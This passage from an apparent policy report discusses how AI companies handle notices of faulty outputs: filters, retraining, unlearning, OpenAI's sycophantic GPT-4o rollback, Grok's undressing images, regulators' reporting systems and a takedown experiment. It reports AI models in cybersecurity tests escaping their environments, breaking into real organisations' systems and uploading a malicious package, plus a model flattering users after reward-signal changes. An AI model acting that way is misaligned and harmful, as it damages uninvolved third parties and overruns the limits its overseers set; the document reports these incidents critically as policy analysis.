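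| Block a phrase | Hours | Other wordings | True statements that contain the phrase |
| Filter with a classifier | Days to weeks | Requests unlike the examples it learned from | Questions that resemble dangerous ones |
| Change the system instructions | Hours | Products with their own instructions | Direct answers on nearby subjects |
| Train the model further | Weeks to months | Situations unlike the new examples | Hard to predict |
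| Make the model unlearn something | Weeks to months | Knowledge that survives in the weights | Related knowledge |
| Withdraw a feature | Hours | Other routes to the same output | Everything else the feature did |
| Return to an earlier model | About a day | Faults the earlier model shares | Every improvement since |

### Filters and instructions

A phrase block compares text with a list. Such a block made ChatGPT break off at Brian Hood's name. A classifier is a second model that scores each prompt or answer for danger, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous text but also more of the harmless text.

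Anthropic measured both effects in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested filters against people trying to extract information about weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model cost about 24 percent more. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean 50,000 refusals a day, mostly affecting people whose work is close to the forbidden subject, such as chemistry teachers.

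This kind of filter can detect a subject much more easily than a mistake. To block the tenfold dose without also blocking the correct one, it would need the correct dose for comparison, perhaps from an approved list.

System instructions are text that the company adds to the start of every conversation. The company could use them to tell the model to check any dose against the official range before answering. The change takes effect at once and needs no training, but the model may not follow the instruction every time. A business that builds its own product on the same model usually writes its own instructions, so its customers would not get the fix.

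### Training and unlearning

Further training changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the usual process. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. In the heart medicine case, engineers could train the model on correct answers to many versions of the woman's question.

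Retraining a model to fix one kind of answer can make others worse, because the same weights produce them all. The developer has to check for this, so it tends to save up fixes and release them together. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after its launch in ChatGPT. Someone whose complaint requires retraining might wait a couple of months even if the developer accepts it immediately.

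Unlearning is training that aims to make a model lose specific information. In a common version, engineers look for weights that minimise

*R − λ × F*

Here *R* is the model's error on material it should keep, *F* is its error on material it should forget, and *λ* is the weight given to forgetting. A larger *λ* removes more of the target material but also does more damage to related knowledge. For example, a model that can no longer give the recipe for a nerve agent may also be worse at explaining pesticides.

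Information often survives unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With the methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the information they were meant to forget. That rose to 83 percent when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper machines. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change.

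Unlearning could suit a complaint about private information or weapons instructions. It is a poor remedy when a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine, because patients need it to give the right one, and if unlearning removes both, the model may produce a dose that has no basis.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can reverse a change, and how users' ratings can help cause a fault. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

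By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got it first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

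For this update, OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to its reward signals. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The ratings and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings are a probable contributor, not a proven sole cause.

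The ratings were also falsely reassuring before the release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

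Flags have the same weakness as those ratings. People may well flag a correct answer they dislike, but they have little reason to complain at the time when a chatbot flatters them into a reckless decision. Training a model directly on flags would therefore teach it to please the people who flag. It is safer to use flags to decide what to investigate, and to let a reviewer with outside evidence decide what a good answer would be.

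Rolling back worked here because the fault was a few days old and OpenAI had a version without it. If the previous model had also given the tenfold dose, the company would have lost its improvements to memory and fresher data without fixing the error.

### Grok's successive restrictions

xAI's problem in January 2026 came from a feature. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch of Grok's image editing to 29 December 2025. Users of X were soon asking it to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied images from posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent, according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the number of images at about three million, as DutchNews' *Dutch ban Elon Musk’s Grok undressing app over abusive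 images* (2026) reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse material.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain what it was doing (Ofcom, 2026). X then introduced restrictions in stages. It first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, though non-subscribers could still edit images, according to Quartz. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

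Two days later X announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. According to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, this covered Grok inside X but not the separate Grok app. X said it would block such editing in all Grok products in countries where it is illegal. Whether a person was protected therefore depended on which app the abuser used and in which country.

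Nine Reuters reporters tested the result with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that the public account was no longer producing the same flood of pictures. The chatbot itself was another matter. The full figures appear in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
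|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. When they gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same requests, all three refused every time. Other companies had evidently found a way to stop at least the crudest requests, so xAI could not plausibly claim the fault was unavoidable.

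The two rows do not establish progress. With so few requests, the true change could be anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3, and a different mix of prompts could also have shifted the rate. The reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each round for an 80 percent chance of confirming a fall of the size they saw. xAI could have run thousands, but it did not say what it had changed between the rounds. Fontana and colleagues' data from February and March showed that the public account was also producing harmful outputs.

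### Regulators and a Dutch judge

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. In Britain, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact, offers search or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom could therefore pursue X, where the pictures spread, but not xAI, which ran the model. Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts they controlled.

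Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online abuse, thought the regulators were too slow and went to court, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). X and xAI told the Amsterdam District Court that they had installed filters, but Offlimits brought screenshots of sexualised pictures that people had made since. On 26 March the judge ruled that the companies had not shown that their measures worked (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The fact that users typed the prompts did not excuse the companies.

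The judge banned them from creating undressed images of Dutch residents without explicit consent, and banned X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make the illegal pictures. Penalties can reach €100,000 a day, and both companies had to confirm in writing how they had complied. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The judgment itself covers people who live in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there.

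This burden of proof is the most useful part of the ruling for other AI complaints. A notifier can show with a few screenshots that a fault persists, but only the company can measure how often it occurs. If the company has to produce that measurement, it can no longer just describe its filters.

The case was still unresolved at the end of the year. In July a British MP, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content but had made no finding (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*). The Commission's investigation was still pending in early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators do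 not enforce the existing ones. She found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them.

### Copies that nobody can recall

xAI and OpenAI could at least change their products, because they ran the models on their own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can't edit those copies, switch off a feature in them or move their users to an earlier version. They can release a repaired model, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. Filters that the developer ran as separate programs do not come with the weights unless the user installs them, and people can retrain a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests.

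A notice to a hosting site can still help. Model hubs store weights that users upload, so takedown law fits them better than it fits a chatbot. If someone posts a model built to undress real people, the hub can remove it, making it harder for newcomers to find. Removing a general model because it gives a wrong dose would be excessive, but the hub could put a warning on the download page and forward the notice to the developer.

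Many people use an open model through a company's app rather than downloading it themselves. That company can add a filter or switch models if it hears about the fault. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want the proposed disclosure centre to send reports to model hubs and app developers as well as to the original developer.

### What staydown would mean for a behaviour

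A hub can stop an identical file from being uploaded again by using a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Ofcom reports that, after it took enforcement action, services that had been used to distribute child sexual abuse material adopted hash-matching. Some image-matching tools also recognise resized copies of a picture. But a model's ordinary hash changes if someone rounds its weights or trains it for a few more minutes, and the altered model may still give the same wrong dose.

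In text, the same error can be worded in many ways. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 0.25 milligrams. "Take 2.5 milligrams", "two and a half milligrams" and "ten of the small tablets" could all give the same dangerous dose, though they share few words. "Never take 2.5 milligrams" adds only one word to the first answer, but it is good advice. A filter that matched the wording of the first answer would miss the other two and block the warning.

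Under copyright staydown, a platform checks whether a new upload is the work that the owner identified. A company dealing with a faulty behaviour has to check whether the model still tends to make the mistake, which it can do only by testing. It has to repeat the tests on every new version, since retraining can bring back an old fault. OpenAI did something like this after the GPT-4o episode, when it began adding tests for flattery to its pre-release checks. A company could likewise turn the woman's question, in a few hundred wordings, into a test that every later model has to pass.

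### A duty to reduce the rate

A law that tells companies to "act" on notices about a behaviour has to define success. China's duty to correct the model does not define it. The Dutch ruling sets a very strict standard, under which X may not offer Grok while anyone can still misuse it in the forbidden way. That standard is defensible for a feature that undresses strangers, since people lose little if the feature disappears. It would be a mistake for medicine, because no developer can promise that its model will never get a dose wrong. The only safe way to comply would be to stop answering, which would deprive nurses of thousands of correct answers to prevent one wrong one.

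For most faults, a better duty would be to reduce the rate of bad outputs below a stated level by a stated date and to show the test results. Longpre and Appel already recommend that people who report a flaw say how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. The developer could repeat that measurement to close the notice.

A company needs a large test to show that an error is rare. If a model gives no wrong answers in *n* tries, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the one-in-1,000 dose error now occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, it would need about 30,000 answers in a row without the error. Software could mark that many answers if it had a reliable list of doses to check them against. Testing for delusions or flattery is much harder because people disagree about what counts as a failure, so a law might have to accept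 a smaller sample marked by experts.

A company could game its wrong-answer rate by refusing every question. In a hypothetical case, a million people ask about the medicine and 1,000 get the wrong dose. Blocking the subject would eliminate the wrong answers but leave all million people without an answer, while a repair might leave 80 wrong answers and cause 5,000 needless refusals. A duty that counted only wrong answers would favour the block, so the company should also have to report how often the model still answers related harmless questions correctly. The test should use wordings the engineers did not use in training and cover every product that uses the model, since testing only Grok's public account would have missed most of what Reuters found.

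Deadlines for reviewing complaints are easier to enforce, but meeting them doesn't show that the fault has been fixed. In a separate agreement with Ofcom about hate and terrorism posts, X promised to review reports within 24 hours on average, to assess at least 85 percent within 48 hours and to submit figures every quarter, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. An AI company could meet all those targets for reports of wrong doses while its model kept giving wrong doses.

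A severe fault needs a temporary measure, such as a new instruction or a narrow filter, until the repair is ready. The law should make that measure expire unless the company renews it with new test results, so that it doesn't replace the repair. A small provider that licenses its model from a developer can't retrain it, so it should be required to filter what it can and forward the notice to the developer.

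## What regulators can do with reports from the public

A developer that receives one good notice can look up the conversation, test the model and change it. A regulator usually has no logs and can't alter a model, so it can learn little from a single report of a tenfold dose. It needs to know whether other people got the same answer, whether other chatbots give it too, and whether the company already knew. Reports from the public are useful to a regulator mainly for finding patterns and deciding where to investigate.

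A regulator that receives reports about several companies can sometimes see a pattern that no single company can. Suppose 12 people report that an AI model gave them the same wrong dose, four to each of three companies. Each company sees only four complaints and may blame the way people phrased their questions. A regulator that received all 12 might suspect a shared cause, such as an error on a medical website that all three companies' models learned from. But it would receive all 12 only if people knew where to send them, and in 2026 people have few places to send such reports.

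### California's portal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The portal is open, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes submissions as confidential. Under the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, a report has four parts:

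- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful models.

The form is short, but most people will be unable to complete the second item. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of qualifying incident: someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results; a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm; or a loss of control over the model causes death or bodily injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic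 risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The tenfold dose would not qualify even if it killed the woman's father. If it killed 60 patients in 60 homes, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident, and a wrong dose is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Most qualifying events would happen inside a company, where the public can't see them.

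The law also treats developers and the public differently. A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. OES must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

Nobody can obtain the reports under California's public records law. OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. A public report that OES never opened would not appear in the summary. The Institute for Law & AI points out that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, although it can pass reports to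 other agencies.

There is a good argument for starting with a narrow definition. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) examines how US agencies collect reports about medicines, transport and digital security. It warns that broad criteria can make genuine threats hard to find among low-priority reports, which fits the earlier arithmetic on triage. But it recommends the narrow definition only for compulsory reports, with voluntary reporting for less severe harms. California applied one narrow definition to both compulsory and voluntary reports, so the public can report only what developers already have to report.

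### Two routes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates reports by companies from complaints by everyone else. The table is based on the text as amended in July 2026, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Article 73 | Article 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Any person or organisation |
| Subject | A serious incident | A suspected breach of the Act |
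| Sender's deadline | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | None |
| What the authority must do | Take appropriate measures within 7 days | Take the complaint into account |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 |

According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the Article 73 duty begins in 2027 for high-risk systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and in 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date was August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the Council of the EU text.

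A general chatbot that answers a question about heart medicine probably belongs to neither group, unless the company offers it for a medical purpose. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but again the company decides whether to report one.

The woman can now complain under Article 85, but she must have grounds to think somebody broke the Act, and a wrong dose is not in itself a breach. Someone whom Grok had undressed in a photograph would have a much stronger case. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, including safeguards "to correct observed or reported misuse". A company that ignores reports is therefore closer to breaking the law. This rule resembles takedown, but the company has to correct the system as well as deal with the picture.

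Complaints about the best-known chatbots should end up with the European Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. The Office can act on an Article 85 complaint, demand information, inspect premises and order a company to keep its data, which could include the conversation that led to the complaint.

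A person who complains has no right to a decision or to a reply by a set date. By contrast, if a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a case, the Office must tell that authority within four months whether it will act.

### A voluntary American database

Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), in the US Congress on 18 June. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, would run a voluntary reporting programme and set up a national database of AI flaws. The bill also calls for considering how to track incidents.

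The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in nearly the same words as Longpre and colleagues do, so the tenfold dose would count as a flaw even if nobody took it.

It is less clear whether the woman could report it. The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross describes a programme "through which AI developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their models". The bill text mentions industry, universities, nonprofits, civil society and public bodies as possible sources, but not individuals. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a federal hub that would also take reports from the public, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. They preferred NIST partly because it doesn't enforce rules, which might make companies more willing to share information with it, though it also means NIST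 couldn't order a repair.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously in June 2026, but the full House does not seem to have voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action on it.

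### What a count of reports can hide

Regulators of medicines and vehicles have decades of experience with public reports. Americans can report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration and car faults to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Gailmard and colleagues call these adverse event reporting systems. The systems are passive, meaning the agency waits for people to submit reports.

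Most people don't report harms. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems can receive too few reports, with details missing, even when the law protects the people who report. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

A regulator could allow for underreporting if the share of incidents that go unreported stayed the same, but publicity changes it. Complaints to NHTSA about Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly rose sharply after a fatal crash and a large recall in 2009. Some of those cars did have sticking pedals or floor mats that trapped the pedal, but they had not become more dangerous in the month the story broke.

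The number of reports depends on three things:

*reports = uses × fault rate × reporting rate*

An agency that sees only the total can't tell which of them has changed. Suppose two chatbots both answer questions about doses, with these invented figures for one year:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses | 200 million | 10 million |
| Share of answers that are dangerous | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
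| Dangerous answers | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports, if users report 1% of dangerous answers | 200 | 100 |
| Reports, if a news story raises A's rate to 5% | 1,000 | 100 |

Chatbot A is ten times safer per question, but it gets twice as many reports as B, and ten times as many after the news story. To compare their safety per question, a regulator would need to know how many questions each chatbot gets, which only the companies know. The report count is still partly informative, because A produces twice as many dangerous answers, and a regulator that wanted to prevent the most harm might reasonably start with A.

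Drug regulators have a partial solution when they don't know how many people take a medicine. They compare the mix of complaints instead of the number, using the proportional reporting ratio:

*PRR = (a / A) ÷ (b / B)*

Here *a* is the number of reports about one problem with one product, and *A* is the total number of reports about that product. *b* and *B* are the same counts for all other products. If 60 of a chatbot's 2,000 reports concern wrong doses, as do 100 of the 10,000 reports about other chatbots, the ratio is 3 percent divided by 1 percent, or 3. Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001 that a ratio of at least 2, with at least three reports and a test to rule out chance, should count as a signal worth examining.

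Popularity mostly cancels out of the ratio, because a chatbot with ten times as many users should get about ten times as many complaints of every kind. Publicity distorts the ratio, because a story about one chatbot's wrong doses raises *a* much more than the rest of *A*. The ratio can also miss a fault, because if thousands of people complain about the same chatbot's politics, the share of complaints about doses falls even though the doses are as bad as before. A chatbot made for patients will also attract more complaints about medicine than one made for programmers.

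### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

A few reports can be enough if the agency knows what to compare the number with. US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. By early July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system, which accepts reports from anyone, had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside another part.

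The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew roughly how common the condition was and that doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of the vaccine. From this, it calculated that 14 to 16 infants would develop the condition by chance in the week after a dose. The system had received only 11 reports of such cases for those doses, so simply comparing the two numbers would have suggested that the vaccine did not raise the risk.

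The CDC's staff knew, however, that many cases go unreported. Most of the reports followed the first dose, and a few cases had already appeared in trials. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The reports did not prove that the vaccine caused the condition, but they helped the CDC decide what to investigate. A later study compared infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not, and estimated that the vaccine caused about one case per 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

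### The Audi 5000

Reports can also point to the wrong cause. In November 1986 the American television programme *60 Minutes* featured owners of the Audi 5000 who said their cars had shot forward while they were pressing the brake. More complaints followed. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991, although the programme was probably not the only reason.

In 1989 a government study of sudden acceleration concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. It also found that a fault in the Audi's idle control could cause a brief surge, which may have startled some drivers into pressing it. The owners were reporting real accidents, and even a real fault, but most had misunderstood what happened.

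Chatbot users could make the same kind of mistake. Someone may report that a chatbot invented a dose when the number came from a document they pasted in earlier. The conversation log would quickly show where the number came from, whereas the Audi investigators had no recording of the driver's feet.

AI regulators have another advantage over the CDC, which needed months and hundreds of sick infants to test its suspicion. A regulator with access to the model could ask it about the heart medicine 30,000 times and count the wrong answers, so the regulator would only need reports to learn which question to ask. This works less well for harms that build up over months of conversation, such as a chatbot's encouragement of a delusion. For those, a regulator would still need something like the CDC's study.

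### Break-ins that the victims missed

Some AI behaviour produces no public reports because nobody outside the company knows that an AI was involved. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

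According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of these break-ins happened in April. When Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Several others each had part of the evidence. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. PyPI could tell that the package was dangerous, but had no obvious way to know that an AI in a safety test had written it. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets, whose owners could have seen little more than unexplained traffic. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had access to the full records, but neither had checked them closely enough.

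Even a victim who had noticed the break-in would have had no obvious place to report it as an AI incident, though the police or a cybersecurity agency would have taken a report of the break-in itself. California's portal would probably not have been the right place, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did. It was also unclear from public information whether SB 53 covered Anthropic. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. Article 73 of the AI Act did not yet apply to anyone. In its July account, Anthropic lists Irregular, the victims and PyPI as having been notified. It mentions no regulator, though it may have told one privately.

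The first account was also incomplete. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. Staff found the records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

It also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and acted recklessly. A regulator that closed the case based on the July explanation would have recorded the cause as a badly configured test.

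Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both accounts, and another company might have published neither. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, appeared after the company's disclosure. Croxton and colleagues think such databases, which rely mainly on news reports, probably capture a small fraction of incidents.

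Government testers can see more. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute therefore did not depend on the developer to find out.

### Would a public record punish popular products?

Anyone can look up reports in the American systems for medicines and vaccines. The EU's AI Office will publish its enforcement decisions but not the complaints that led to them, and California will publish totals at most. An AI company might defend this secrecy by pointing to chatbot A, which had the better safety record but ten times as many reports. If those reports were public, journalists would rank the products by complaints, customers would leave the safer one, and competitors would have a reason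 to add complaints. Audi's experience suggests that the loss of customers can be large.

The company is also best able to correct the impression, because it knows how many questions people asked and can publish the figure or let a regulator check it. A regulator can compare a chatbot with its own earlier versions, because the number of users changes less between them, and can treat a rise in complaints as a reason to test the model, not as proof of a fault. An engineering study largely cleared the Audi, and it would have been useful even if the complaints had stayed private.

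Without an outside record, the developer decides what counts as an incident, when to look for one and how to describe it, and the public can't dispute records it never sees. People who report wrong dosage advice to different companies have no way of finding each other. A public count will sometimes be unfair to a popular chatbot, but the company can publish data to correct it.

Such a record would still have missed the break-ins, because the victims had nothing to report. To detect behaviour of that kind, regulators need to require reports from developers and run their own tests. California would have to widen its definition for the developers' reports to help.

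## Rules that make notices more accurate and decisions fairer

Even with a public record and a regulator that runs its own tests, the company that receives a notice usually makes the first decision about it and often the final one. Legislators, platforms and researchers have tried several ways to improve these decisions. Most of these methods are for copyright or social media, and few have been properly tested.

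### A game with mazes

Providers remove too much, and uploaders rarely object. Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested a remedy for these two linked failures in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University. One student in each pair played the provider and the other the uploader, but the instructions called them only player A and player B.

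In each round the provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing the material and "no" for keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution, so half the imaginary notices were valid. The uploader saw the same maze for 30 seconds, because people usually know their own material better than a host does. Both started the round with 10 tokens, and the payoffs imitated takedown law:

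- A removal cost the uploader 4 tokens, right or wrong, and cost the provider nothing.
- Each time the provider wrongly kept material up, its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points.
- The uploader could pay 2 tokens for a counter-notice, but the computer delivered only a quarter of them. A delivered counter-notice let the provider reconsider.

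Under these rules, an uploader ends up with fewer tokens on average by filing a counter-notice than by accepting a removal. If he accepts, he keeps 6 tokens. If he objects, he ends with 8 tokens at best when the computer delivers his counter-notice and 4 when it doesn't, an average of 5.

Everyone played 15 rounds this way. For the next 15, 72 students kept the same rules, while the other 76 also had an outside dispute body, a computer that always ruled correctly. An uploader whose counter-notice had failed could pay 5 tokens to take the case there. If the uploader won, the provider had to reverse its decision and pay the uploader 8 tokens. The uploader would finish with 11 tokens after a win and 1 token in debt after a loss. If the provider never backed down, contesting a removal was therefore worthwhile only for an uploader who was at least 58 percent sure of winning.

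| Last 15 rounds | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that the uploader contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Uploader's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

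Without the dispute body, the providers' error rate rose from 28 percent in the first half to 42 percent in the second as they learned that removal was safe, and uploaders learned to give up.

With the dispute body, providers removed less, but they also left up more material that they should have removed, so their first decisions were not significantly more accurate overall. Most of the improvement came from uploaders who took their cases to the body. They did so in 90 of 97 opportunities and won 58 times.

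The 17-point difference in final outcomes makes the remedy look slightly better than it was. The students who got the dispute body had already reached the right outcome 70 percent of the time in their first 15 rounds, before they had it. They then improved by 5 points, which could be chance. Fiala and Husovec reply that providers would otherwise have got worse with experience, as the other group did. That is plausible, but it would mean the body mainly prevented a decline.

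### From the laboratory to a chatbot

The students' referee never made a mistake, and the provider had to obey it. Europe's dispute bodies can't force platforms to follow their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe also says the share of cases in which platforms send it the disputed content has stopped growing. A dispute body could do better with some AI complaints, because it wouldn't have to wait for the company to send anything. It could ask the chatbot the question about the heart medicine and compare the answers with the approved dose. It would have no such advantage in a dispute about whether an answer was politically biased.

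In the game, removing material cost the provider nothing unless the uploader objected. An AI company facing a $500,000 repair is instead tempted to reject a valid notice. A fee for wrong decisions would therefore have to cover wrongly rejected notices as well as excessive blocks. Fiala and Husovec warn that too heavy a penalty for removal could make providers leave illegal material up, and the payoffs in their own experiment may have encouraged this. A wrong removal that reached the dispute body cost the provider 8 tokens, while wrongly keeping something up cost it at most 5 on average, a tenth of the 50 tokens it could earn in a set.

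Every uploader in the game also had a personal stake in the outcome. The woman who reported the tenfold dose already knows the right one, so she gains nothing personally from a repair. She would probably not bother to report it if she had to pay a deposit, even one refunded if she proved right. A deposit is hardest on poor people, who may be unable to spare $50 for three months however sure they are. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that their experiment does not cover cases where the lost material is worth less than the cost of complaining. They suggest letting users hand such cases cheaply to charities.

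One result should apply well to flagged AI outputs. The threat of the dispute body raised the accuracy of first decisions on easy mazes from 61 to 74 percent, but accuracy on difficult mazes stayed at about 55 percent. A penalty can make a reviewer try harder, but it can't help her answer a question that is too hard for the time she has. To judge a disputed dose for a patient with kidney disease, the company needs a pharmacist and a longer deadline.

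### Trusted flaggers

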